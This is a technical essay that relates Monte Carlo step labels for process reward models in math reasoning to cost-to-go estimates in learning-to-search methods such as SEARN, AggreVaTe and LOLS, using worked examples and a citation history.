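# Monte Carlo step labels in process reward models as estimates of cost-to-go

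## Step labels, completions and the cost of a partial answer

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution written by a language model. Developes use the scores to choose among finished solutions or to steer a solution while the language model is still writing it. Training a PRM requires example steps with numerical labels. Since 2023, many of these labels have come from having a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Researchers in structured prediction, the area of machine learning concerned with outputs made of many interdependent parts, had evaluated partial outputs in much the same way since the 2000s. They let a policy finish the output and recorded the loss at the end. The expected value of that loss is called the cost-to-go.

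An example comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, then 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

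All three steps are right, so it is natural to score each one 1. But a score for how safe the solution is at each point would be lower after the first step than after the second, because more work remains and there is more room for a slip. If the second step had read 8 × 10 = 80, it would deserve a 0 as a conversion from dozens, but a solver who reread the work might still catch the slip and answer 6.

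### From one score to a score per step

The first reward models for these problems gave each whole solution a single score. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a language model, labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and kept the one the second model ranked highest, a procedure now called best-of-N. A model trained to predict whether a solution's final answer is right is called an outcome reward model (ORM).

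Final answers are easy to check, but a correct one can come from bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, which asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", doubled the 6, and got the correct answer, 12. To measure how common such errors were, annotators read solutions with correct final answers. For a model trained only on final-answer correctness, 19.8% of those solutions contained at least one bad step, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models' final answers were wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). The bad-step figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed.

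*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem with wrong final answers, that of credit assignment. On hard problems, most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns very little from one more failed solution. A label on each step shows where the solution went wrong.

Uesato and colleagues had no reliable way to produce such labels by program, so they used human annotators. They also tried an earlier automatic method, which labels steps by a rule of thumb based on the results of intermediate calculations. With reward models trained that way, 15.9% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% with human labels. The human labels took more work. The team tested 91 candidate annotators, kept 21, and later discarded the work of four. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, and the budget covered only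 problems on which the model's majority vote had failed.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about eighty times as many step labels. Their labelers read solutions to problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. Before the main phase, each labeler had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly, because the PRM was sure to have missed an error in these. The labelers produced 1,085,590 labels. After filtering, about 800,000 remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and this dataset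 is called PRM800K.

When the PRM trained on step labels chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM and the ORM were trained on different data, so the gap between them may not be due to step labels alone. But step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions, with the large PRM supplying the labels instead of humans.

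Harder material takes longer to label. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematically trained annotators grade recent models' answers to Olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Grading 1,860 steps took over 500 hours including reviews, or at least 16 minutes a step. A survey from August 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, still calls obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for PRMs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to avoid human annotation in *Math-Shepherd* by having a language model complete each partial solution and using the final answers to label the steps.

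### Why a single decision has no loss

Researchers in structured prediction had met the same difficulty. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the sentence "John saw Mary", the tagger starts with three empty slots and fills them from left to right. Every complete tagging, such as noun-verb-noun or noun-verb-verb, has a loss that measures its distance from the correct one, but a partial tagging has no loss.

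With a simple enough loss, one could attribute loss to each decision as soon as it is made. Hamming loss counts the wrong tags, so a wrong tag adds 1 whatever comes after it. Even then, the mistake may add more than 1 to the total loss, because later decisions depend on earlier ones. For example, a tagger that mistakes "saw" for a noun may then mistag "Mary".

Other losses cannot be split across steps. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, give the example of F-score over segments, a common measure for tasks such as finding names in a text. It equals twice the number of correctly marked segments, divided by the number of marked segments plus the number of true ones. Marking "New" as the start of a name adds nothing to the score until the name is complete, and the amount it then adds depends on how many other segments the tagger marks in the same output.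 The check on an arithmetic answer is a more extreme case, because it gives a single right-or-wrong result at the end, and no part of that result belongs to any one step.

Daumé and colleagues addressed this by taking the decision, letting a policy complete the output, and using the resulting loss as the decision's cost. If the policy involves chance, they recommend averaging over many runs. Methods that train a policy on such costs belong to a family called learning to search.

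A policy trained only to copy correct decisions can learn to make serious mistakes, because every mistake counts equally in training. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a learner that imitates an expert driver near a cliff. If the learner only minimizes its disagreements with the expert, driving straight off the edge can look like a good plan, because from then on the expert just keeps going straight and is very easy to imitate. Even a crude estimate of the cost-to-go would lead the learner to avoid that plan.

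### Policies, success and cost

A prefix s is the problem plus the steps so far. A policy π is anything that chooses the next step given the prefix. For language models, the policy is usually the model together with a rule for sampling from it. Adding a step a to a prefix fully determines the next prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

Scoring a step involves two policies, which may be the same model. The roll-in policy writes the prefix, and the roll-out policy finishes the output after the step. Chang and colleagues use these terms; Wang and colleagues call the roll-out policy a completer, and Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call it a prover in *Rewarding Progress*. Learning to search usually also starts from a reference policy, which its designers build from the correct output. For tagging, this policy writes the correct tag in each slot.

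The success value of a step is the probability that the roll-out policy reaches the right final answer after it:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r],

where r is 1 if the finished solution has the right answer and 0 if not, and the average runs over all the ways π might finish. In reinforcement learning the same symbol normally stands for an expected sum of rewards. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, show why it reduces to a probability here: every reward before the last is zero, the last is 0 or 1, and nothing discounts it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the name "prefix success probability" and treats it as a hidden quantity, of which the share of successful completions is only an estimate.

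Cost-to-go is the expected final loss under the same roll-out, C^π(s, a) = E[ℓ]. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then ℓ = 1 − r, and taking averages gives

C^π = 1 − Q^π.

Chang and colleagues use Q^π for expected loss, and Ross and Bagnell use it for expected future cost, so a small Q is good in their papers, whereas Setlur and colleagues use it for the likelihood of success. From here on, Q means success and C means cost, whatever letter the original paper used. The identity Q^π = 1 − C^π holds only for right-or-wrong losses. Under Hamming loss or F-score, C^π is still an expected loss, but 1 − C^π is no longer the probability of a right answer.

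Setlur and colleagues define the advantage of a step, A^π, as Q^π(s, a) minus the average of Q^π over the steps π might have written at s. That average is the success rate from s, so the advantage is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it.

Suppose a middling model answers the cookie problem correctly 60% of the time when it starts with no steps written. The table gives invented success rates for the same model after each step of the correct solution, and after the error in the second step.

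| Step | Valid in itself? | Q^π | C^π | A^π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | yes | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 8 × 12 = 96 cookies | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| 8 × 10 = 80 cookies (in place of 96) | no | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| 80 ÷ 16 = 5 each (after the slip) | depends on the rule | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The advantages along a solution add up to its final result minus the starting success rate, which is +0.40 for the correct solution and −0.60 for the one with the slip. Each advantage is one step's share of that difference, and the shares would change with a stronger or weaker model.

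### Valid in itself, or likely to end well

The table's second column gives step correctness, which concerns what is already written, and the third gives success value, which concerns what a particular policy will probably do next. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for models that judge the current step, and call a model that predicts future success a value model. They note that the two can differ because a completing model can reach a right answer from a wrong step or fail from a right one.

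Correctness and success value differ more on steps that follow an error. In the last row of the table, the division is sound but the 80 is wrong. Pandit and colleagues mark a step as incorrect if it rests on an earlier mistake, and Uesato and colleagues mark every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at that point. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train only on the position of the first error, on the grounds that correctness may become ambiguous after it. Success value needs no such rule, since any prefix has some chance of leading to a correct answer.

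Human labels also depend partly on what can follow a step. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to flag a step if it was incorrect, or if the right solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. PRM800K similarly requires a positive step to make progress. But an annotator judging whether the solution is still reachable imagines a competent solver, whereas Q^π depends on one specific model with its own rate of mistakes.

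On easy problems, a step's correctness and its estimated chance of leading to a right answer can be similar. Yu and colleagues show that a model trained with squared error to predict the final verdict from every prefix should, at the optimum, output the share of sampled solutions through that prefix that ended correctly. This share estimates the success value under the model that wrote the solutions, so in theory such an outcome reward model (ORM) is a value model. Yet when Uesato and colleagues tested their ORM's predictions at each step, they matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They also warn against generalising the result beyond maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

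Researchers disagree about which quantity a PRM should report. Pandit and colleagues criticize PRMs for measuring only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. Setlur and colleagues want this forward-looking measure, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer. Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the score. Checking a proof requires step correctness, while a search for the right final answer can make good use of success values. Gadetsky and colleagues note in a footnote that the literature uses "PRM" in both senses. As late as September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes Math-Shepherd as estimating step correctness, and the value model of Yu and colleagues as learning the probability of reaching a correct answer. In *Math-Shepherd*, however, Wang and colleagues defined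 a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which is the forward-looking sense.

According to *SCAN* (2025), a paper on noise in completion labels, a PRM trained on these labels estimates only the completing model's chance of reaching the answer. Ross and Bagnell had raised a similar worry about costs. In their example, an expert driver prefers a short road between cliffs. The learner cannot stay on that road but could manage a longer, safer one. Costs computed from the expert's driving lead the learner to choose the short road anyway. Is the share of successful completions strictly an estimate of cost-to-go, apart from the sign? If so, does it inherit the faults of the policy that produced the completions?

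## How the two procedures match, term by term

The share of successful completions is an unbiased estimate of one minus the completer's cost-to-go, as a short proof shows. The two procedures differ more in the steps surrounding this estimate than in the estimate itself, and some of those differences limit how the labels can be used.

### How learning to search prices a decision

SEARN, Daumé and colleagues' algorithm, turns one structured problem into many small classification problems. It needs training inputs with their correct outputs, a loss function, a way to build an output one decision at a time, and an initial policy. The initial policy may use the correct outputs. At each prefix, it takes the action that leads to the lowest loss if every later decision is also the best available.

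Take the sentence "John saw Mary" again. One round of training runs as follows.

1. **Roll in.** The current policy tags the sentence from left to right, and every prefix on the way becomes a training case. Suppose it has tagged "John" as a noun and has reached "saw".
2. **Try each action.** SEARN tries noun, verb and every other tag for "saw".
3. **Roll out.** After each of these tags, the current policy tags the rest of the sentence.
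4. **Record the loss.** The loss function compares each finished tagging with the correct one.
5. **Subtract the best.** SEARN takes the lowest expected loss among the actions and subtracts it from all of them. The best action then costs 0, and any other action costs whatever it adds to the loss.
6. **Train.** The prefix and its list of costs go to a cost-sensitive classifier. An ordinary classifier learns which class is correct, while a cost-sensitive one learns from a cost for every class and tries to keep the total low.

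In the notation of the previous section, with h for the current policy, the cost after subtraction is

regret(s, a) = C^h(s, a) − min over a′ of C^h(s, a′).

SEARN then mixes the new classifier into the current policy. At each decision, a random draw determines whether the new classifier or the old policy acts. The initial policy has less influence with each round, and at the end SEARN drops it because it needs the correct tags, which new sentences don't have.

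Since the mixed policy involves chance, a single roll-out gives only a noisy estimate of the expected loss. Daumé and colleagues list two alternatives that take less computation than averaging many roll-outs. One is to use a single roll-out anyway, and the other is to approximate the expected loss with the loss that the initial policy would incur from that point. The second typically gave better results, a difference they attribute to noise.

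In AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), Ross and Bagnell's algorithm, the learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries one exploratory action, and an expert then carries out the roll-out to the end. This yields one training example, made of the prefix, the time, the action and the expert's cost-to-go. AggreVaTe adds the example to those from earlier rounds and trains the next policy on all of them.

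AggreVaTe omits the subtraction. The same action still has the lowest cost-to-go, because subtracting the same number from every action at a prefix doesn't change their order. Ross and Bagnell also allow a cost at every step of the task. Setting all the earlier costs to zero matches a loss that arrives only at the end.

LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), from Chang and colleagues, rolls in with the learned policy and tries every action. For each roll-out, it chooses the reference policy with probability β (0.5 in the experiments) and the learned policy otherwise, then follows that policy to the end of the output. A SEARN roll-out can instead switch between policies at every decision.

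LOLS also subtracts the lowest loss observed at the prefix, while SEARN's formula subtracts the lowest expected loss. With one noisy roll-out per action, the lowest observed loss tends to fall below the lowest expected loss. But LOLS subtracts the same number from every action's loss, so the differences between actions are still right on average.

### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

Wang and colleagues first trained language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for one pass over the GSM8K and MATH training problems. They then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and removed duplicates, which left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

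They then labelled every step of every solution. The completer was LLemma-7B, which they had fine-tuned on a collection of maths problems called MetaMATH. Given the problem and the solution up to and including the step, it wrote N = 8 endings. If the final answers of K endings matched the known answer, the soft label was K/8. The hard label was 1 if K was at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

The PRM learns to predict these labels. For a label y and a predicted score p, its training loss is the cross-entropy

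−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which grows as p moves away from y. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on the hard labels, for convenience. With only two possible labels, an ordinary language model can serve as the PRM by predicting one of two special tokens, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential". To score a whole solution, they took the lowest score among its steps.

Other papers use the same procedure but differ in how they set the label. *SCAN* also labels a step 1 if any share of its completions is correct. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses the share of correct completions as the target, on roughly 200,000 solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes both kinds of label as functions of the completing policy, ŷ(π), showing that the same step can have a different label under a different policy.

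### The correspondence

| | SEARN, AggreVaTe and LOLS | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Inputs with correct outputs | Problems with correct final answers |
| Prefix | Partial output | Problem plus steps so far |
| Action | A small decision, such as one tag | One written step |
| Roll-in policy | Mainly the current learned policy | Fixed 7B and 13B generators |
| Actions priced at a prefix | All of them (SEARN, LOLS); one in AggreVaTe's simplest form | The one the generator wrote |
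| Roll-out policy | Current mixed policy (SEARN); expert (AggreVaTe); reference or learned policy by coin flip (LOLS) | LLemma-7B completer |
| Roll-outs per action | One or more | Eight |
| Final loss | Any computable loss | 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one |
| Recorded number | Observed or average loss | Share of right answers, or whether there was any |
| Subtracted from it | Lowest loss at the prefix (SEARN, LOLS); nothing (AggreVaTe) | Nothing |
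| Trained model | A policy that picks actions | A model that scores steps |
| After training | The new policy writes new prefixes, and the cycle repeats | Labelling stops after one batch |

The central rows of the table, from the roll-out to the recorded number, contain the same calculation. Fix a prefix s, a step a and a completer π. Let r_j be 1 if the j-th ending reaches the right answer and 0 if not. The completer samples each ending afresh from the same point, so each one succeeds with probability Q^π(s, a). The soft label is y = (r_1 + … + r_N)/N, and its expected value is

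E[y] = (E[r_1] + … + E[r_N])/N = Q^π(s, a) = 1 − C^π(s, a).

The two procedures match for any number of roll-outs N, including N = 1, and they match on each sample of endings as well as in expectation. Each ending has loss ℓ_j = 1 − r_j, so the average loss over the same N endings is exactly 1 − y. If SEARN used LLemma-7B as its policy, with eight roll-outs and a right-or-wrong loss, it would record 3/8 where Math-Shepherd recorded 5/8 for the same endings. Setlur and colleagues also describe the automatic labels of earlier PRMs as estimates of Q^π.

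Training on soft labels preserves the match. If p is the PRM's output, the average cross-entropy over many labels for steps with success value Q is −Q log p − (1 − Q) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −Q/p + (1 − Q)/(1 − p), which equals zero at p = Q. A PRM with enough data and capacity would therefore output the completer's success value. Ross and Bagnell describe a version of AggreVaTe that fits a regression model to the observed costs with squared error, which is also smallest at the mean. If the roll-out policy were the same and the cost were 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, that model's output and the PRM's output would add up to 1 for every step.

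A hard label, however, is 0 only if all eight endings fail, which happens with probability (C^π)^8, so its expected value is 1 − (C^π)^8. If the completer fails 90% of the time after a step, the expected soft label is 0.10 and the expected hard label is about 0.57.

A hard label is still one minus a cost-to-go, but for a different policy, one that runs the completer eight times and submits a correct answer if any of the eight is correct. Setlur and colleagues discuss such policies as Best-of-K, and the perfect version needs the answer key to choose. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their PRM on labels for a roll-out policy that is considerably stronger than LLemma-7B and has some access to the correct output.

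### Every action, or only the one on the page

Trying every action takes many roll-outs, even for tagging. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017) reports that AggreVaTe needs one roll-out for each combination of word and label. A 20-word sentence with 40 possible tags therefore needs 800 roll-outs, each of which may run to the end of the sentence. The paper tests a method that requests only some of the costs. This method saved roll-outs overall, but the savings varied by task, and it helped little with part-of-speech tagging.

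For a language model, an action is a step of one or more sentences, so there are too many possible actions to list. Math-Shepherd labels the step that the generator wrote, usually without another step from the same prefix to compare it with.

Regret can't be computed without the alternatives. Suppose a first step gets a soft label of 2/8. The step hasn't changed the chance of success if the completer normally solves this problem a quarter of the time, but has greatly reduced it if the completer normally solves it nine times in ten. The label is the same in both cases because a success value combines the effect of the step with the difficulty of the position it started from.

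Setlur and colleagues recover part of the missing comparison by using the advantage. Computing the advantage requires no other steps at the same prefix, because the success value before a step is the value after the previous one. They illustrate the benefit with an example of beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions and extends each one. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that ranks by success value keeps the harmful step and discards the prefix where progress was possible.

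SEARN does not have this problem when its classifier acts, because it only chooses among actions at a single prefix. The advantage and the regret also rank those actions in the same order from best to worst. The advantage subtracts the average and the regret compares with the best action, but apart from the change of sign, each shifts all the actions at a prefix by a constant. Zero regret means that no available action was better, whereas zero advantage means only that the step was as good as the policy's average.

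Some PRMs compare steps directly. *MedCoast* (2026), a system for biomedical questions, grows a tree of partial solutions and pairs branches that split from the same prefix. Its PRM learns to rank the better branch higher. This is close to what SEARN does, but MedCoast compares only the branches the model sampled. Its branch scores also combine the share of successful endings with the distance to the nearest success, so they are not pure success values. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li (2024) objects that cross-entropy scores each step independently, and trains on the ranking of success values instead.

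### A policy, or a scorer for somebody else's steps

Learning to search produces a policy that can do the task alone at test time, making one decision after another until it stops, whereas a PRM can only score what another model has written. When Wang and colleagues tested answer selection, LLaMA2-70B, LLemma-34B and DeepSeek-67B each generated 256 solutions per problem, and the PRM chose among them.

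This difference is smaller than it looks, because the regression version of AggreVaTe also trains a scorer. The scorer predicts the cost-to-go of each action, and the policy takes the action with the lowest prediction. A developer who samples five next steps from a language model and keeps the one with the highest PRM score applies the same rule with the sign reversed, although the best step may not be among the five.

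What happens after training seems to me a larger gap in principle than this one, but it is easy to overlook.

In AggreVaTe, the new policy generates the next round of prefixes, so the training data soon includes the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Math-Shepherd labels one batch of solutions from 7B and 13B models, and the trained PRM scores solutions from models of up to 70B. Those models may make different mistakes, at prefixes unlike any in the training data.

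*Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (Welleck, Brantley et al., 2019) gives a general formula for learning-to-search methods. Such a method draws prefixes from a roll-in policy, computes the cost-to-go of every action under a roll-out policy, and trains a model to reduce some measure of error against those costs. AggreVaTe and LOLS result from different choices of the two policies and the error measure. Math-Shepherd fits the formula with small generators for the roll-in, LLemma-7B for the roll-out and cross-entropy as the error measure, except that it estimates the cost-to-go of only one action at each prefix.

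### What the roll-out policy knows

The reference policy in learning to search usually has access to the correct output. *SEARNN* (2017), which applies the approach to recurrent neural networks, uses a reference policy that copies the correct output by default. Welleck and colleagues likewise allow the roll-in and roll-out policies to use the correct text, which is unavailable at test time. Math-Shepherd's completer, by contrast, receives only the problem and the steps so far. After it finishes, a program checks its result against the correct answer.

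A completer with access to the answer would be useless for labelling steps. In tagging, a reference policy that knows every correct tag still cannot remove a wrong tag from the prefix, so the mistake adds to the final loss. In a maths problem with a single final answer, the loss depends only on that answer. After the slip 8 × 10 = 80 in the cookie problem, a completer that knew the answer could write "so each person gets 6". Every step would get a label of 1 and a cost of 0. The labels differ between steps only because the completer sometimes fails, so they depend on where and how often that particular completer fails.

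Chang and colleagues study a variant of their problem, the structured contextual bandit, in which the reference policy has the same limitation. ("Bandit" is the standard term for problems where the learner sees only the result of the action it took.) Their example is the landing page of a large website. Building the page takes many connected decisions about items, positions, sizes and colours. The site can measure how visitors respond to the page it showed, but nobody knows what the ideal page would have been. The reference policy is the existing rule-based system, and the aim is to improve on it.

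The algorithm usually shows the page that its current policy builds. Occasionally it explores by building the page up to a random point, taking one of the K available actions at random, and letting either the reference or the learned policy finish. It then observes the loss, records K times that loss for the action it tried, and records 0 for the others. Each action is tried with probability 1/K, so its expected entry equals its cost-to-go.

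PRM labelling is closer to this setting than to ordinary SEARN or LOLS. It evaluates one action at a prefix, the roll-out policy has no access to the correct output, and the only feedback is the loss on finished outputs. AggreVaTe's simplest form also evaluates a single action, but an expert completes the roll-out.

Two differences from the bandit remain. First, Math-Shepherd takes its steps from a language model that writes some steps far more often than others, and it does not correct for this. A scorer does not need the correction, because a step's average label does not depend on how often the generator writes it. But rarely written steps get few labels, so the PRM has to estimate their scores from similar steps. The second difference is an advantage for Math-Shepherd, because a completer can continue the same prefix eight times, with each attempt checked against the answer key, while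 a website gets only one response to one page.

### When the cost-to-go needs no sampling

For some tasks, researchers can calculate the cost-to-go exactly, without any roll-out. The simplest example is tagging under Hamming loss. If the reference policy assigns the correct tag to every remaining word, the final loss equals the number of wrong tags already assigned. A correct tag for "saw" then has a regret of 0, and a wrong one has a regret of 1.

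The reference policy does not even have to be good. Chang and colleagues point out that under Hamming loss, a bad fixed policy gives the learner the same training signal as the optimal one. It makes the same mistakes in the remaining slots whichever tag "saw" receives, so they cancel when the costs are compared. The mistakes do not cancel for a learned tagger whose later tags depend on its earlier ones.

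Dependency parsing is a harder case with an exact solution. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. It moves through the sentence making small decisions, such as adding a link or setting a word aside for later, and some decisions make certain links impossible. In *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, Goldberg and Nivre (2012) define the loss as the number of correct links missing from the finished parse. The cost of a decision is how much it raises the lowest loss the parser can still reach, which is the same as SEARN's regret with a perfect roll-out policy.

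For the arc-eager parser, one common design, they found that a decision's cost can be computed by counting the correct links it puts out of reach, without searching for the best remaining parse. In their example, "He wrote her a letter," the correct parse links "her" to "wrote". If the parser sets "her" aside without making that link, and can no longer make it, the decision has a cost of 1. The best continuation from there has a loss of 1, but the parser finishes with a loss of 3 if it follows the standard training procedure of the time, which is reliable only while the parser has made no mistakes.

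The best continuation includes a wrong link from "letter" to "her". The exact calculation still assigns this link a cost of 0, because the correct link for "her" was already lost and the wrong one rules out nothing else. A human annotator would mark the link as an error, so cost-to-go differs from correctness even with a perfect roll-out policy and no sampling noise.

Counting lost links works only for some parsers. Goldberg and Nivre, in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, identify the property it requires. If a set of links could form a valid parse and the parser can still reach each link separately, it can also reach them all together. The hybrid parser that Chang and colleagues used to test LOLS has this property, so their optimal reference policy was exact. The popular arc-standard parser lacks it, but Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta (2014) supplied an exact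 method for that parser in *A tabular method for dynamic oracles in transition-based parsing*.

These calculations need a correct output that specifies every part and a loss that counts the parts. A maths problem with a known final answer has neither. The best reachable loss is 0 from any prefix, because a completer with the answer key can always give the right answer, so an exact calculation would assign every step the same cost-to-go. To get values that differ between steps, one has to choose a fallible policy and sample from it.

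### Three steps and two completers

An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. The problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 60, which is 1,830. Three possible first steps are:

- **A:** "Pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. This gives 30 pairs, each adding up to 61."
- **B:** "Pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. This gives 30 pairs, each adding up to 60."
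- **C:** "Add the numbers in order, starting with 1 + 2 = 3."

Step A is correct and leaves one multiplication to do. Step B contains an error, and a solver who misses it will answer 1,800. Step C is correct but leaves 58 additions, any of which can go wrong.

Suppose a weak completer reaches 1,830 with probability 0.5 after A, 0.1 after B and 0.05 after C. It seldom corrects the slip and nearly always makes a mistake in the long addition. A strong completer, which usually corrects the slip and gets the addition right, succeeds with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. A step's expected soft label equals its success probability, its cost is one minus that probability, and its regret is its cost minus the lowest cost among the three steps.

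| Step | Sound? | Weak: soft label | Weak: cost | Weak: regret | Strong: soft label | Strong: cost | Strong: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| B | no | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

An annotator who judges only validity would rate A and C equally and B below them. One who also gives credit for progress might rate A above C, but would still rate B last. The weak completer gives C the lowest label, which ranks a sound step below a mistaken one. The strong completer gives B and C the same label. With either set of labels, no cut-off accepts both A and C while rejecting B.

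Hard labels do not correct the order of the steps. With eight endings from the weak completer, step B gets a label of 1 about 57% of the time and step C about 34%. With the strong completer, all three steps get a label of 1 almost every time.

Mixing the completers as in LOLS does not help either. If the strong completer writes each ending with probability β and the weak one otherwise, the expected label of B exceeds that of C by 0.05 × (1 − β). The two steps tie only when the strong completer writes every ending (β = 1).

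Both sets of labels still work for choosing a next step, because each ranks A first and each completer is most likely to succeed after A. The weak completer's labels also rank B above C, which correctly predicts that completer's results, since it reaches 1,830 more often after the slip than after the long addition. The prediction may be wrong for another solver, such as one that adds reliably but never rereads its work. Collecting more completions would not change these rankings, because the table already contains the exact values that a larger sample would approach.

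## Borrowed or rediscovered: what the papers cite

A soft label equals one minus a cost-to-go whether PRM researchers took the idea from learning to search or rediscovered it. The history is still useful, because someone who knows where a method came from can look up what its earlier users learned about its faults. Reference lists and acknowledgements provide part of that history.

Wang and colleagues write that Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game playing, inspired them to define a step's quality by its potential to reach the right answer. They cite two papers from 2006, one by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári and one by Rémi Coulom, and the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. They cite no paper on SEARN, AggreVaTe or LOLS. Their reference list does include one author from that field, Sean Welleck, first author of *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation*, but for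 his work on LLemma, the model that Math-Shepherd uses as its completer.

### Playing the game to the end

A Go program cannot examine every continuation of a game, so it uses tree search to explore a few. In each round, the program moves down the tree of positions towards a branch that looks promising or that it has rarely tried. It adds a new position there, plays the game to the end, and updates the win counts of all the positions it passed on the way.

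Math-Shepherd keeps only the rollouts from Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays to the end and counts the wins. It builds no tree. Rollouts are older than Monte Carlo tree search. In 1996, Gerald Tesauro and Gregory Galperin used them to improve backgammon programs. For each legal move, their program played out the rest of the game many times with a fixed policy, then made the move with the best average result. SEARN does the same with tags instead of moves and a loss instead of the game's result.

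The term "cost-to-go" comes from dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions made in stages. Policy iteration, one of its standard methods, alternates between computing the cost-to-go of every action under the current policy and building a new policy that always takes the action with the lowest cost-to-go. Dimitri Bertsekas, who developed the theory of roll-outs, treated them as a single round of policy iteration, performed only at the states actually reached and often using simulation instead of exact calculation. SEARN runs repeated rounds, while Math-Shepherd performs the first of these operations once and keeps the results as labels.

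*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept more of the tree search. Its algorithm, OmegaPRM, stores finished solutions in a pool and selects which to examine next, favoring those that went wrong after a promising start, with a bonus for seldom-visited prefixes. It then uses binary search to find the first error. The model writes eight endings from the middle of the solution. If any reaches the right answer, OmegaPRM assumes the error is in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It repeats this on the chosen half until only one step is left.

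Luo and colleagues explain that they could not copy AlphaGo exactly because a Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, whereas a language model can write any number of different next steps. However, a language model can write the rest of a solution with little more computation than a single step takes.

Luo and colleagues base their search on AlphaGo, and they say that their work shares its essence with Math-Shepherd and with MiPS, another 2024 method that labels steps by completing solutions from them. Luo is also an author of MiPS, and the acknowledgements thank Peiyi Wang, Math-Shepherd's first author, for clarifying its details. SEARN, AggreVaTe and LOLS are missing from this reference list too.

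Wang and colleagues called the Monte Carlo estimate a step's potential, while Luo and colleagues later said that it estimates the "correctness level" of the steps so far. They hold that a prefix should count as correct if any completion succeeds, leaving false positives aside. The distinction between potential and correctness hardly arises in Go, because every move is legal and only the chance of winning has to be estimated. Reasoning steps can be invalid, so the roll-out lost part of its justification when researchers applied it to reasoning.

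### Completing sentences

Researchers in text generation had used roll-outs years before Math-Shepherd. A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other: a generator produces examples, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. With text, the discriminator can judge only a finished sequence, but the generator needs feedback on each word. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, had a roll-out policy complete each partial sequence N times and averaged the discriminator's scores:

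Q(s, a) = (1/N) × [D(Y¹) + … + D(Yᴺ)],

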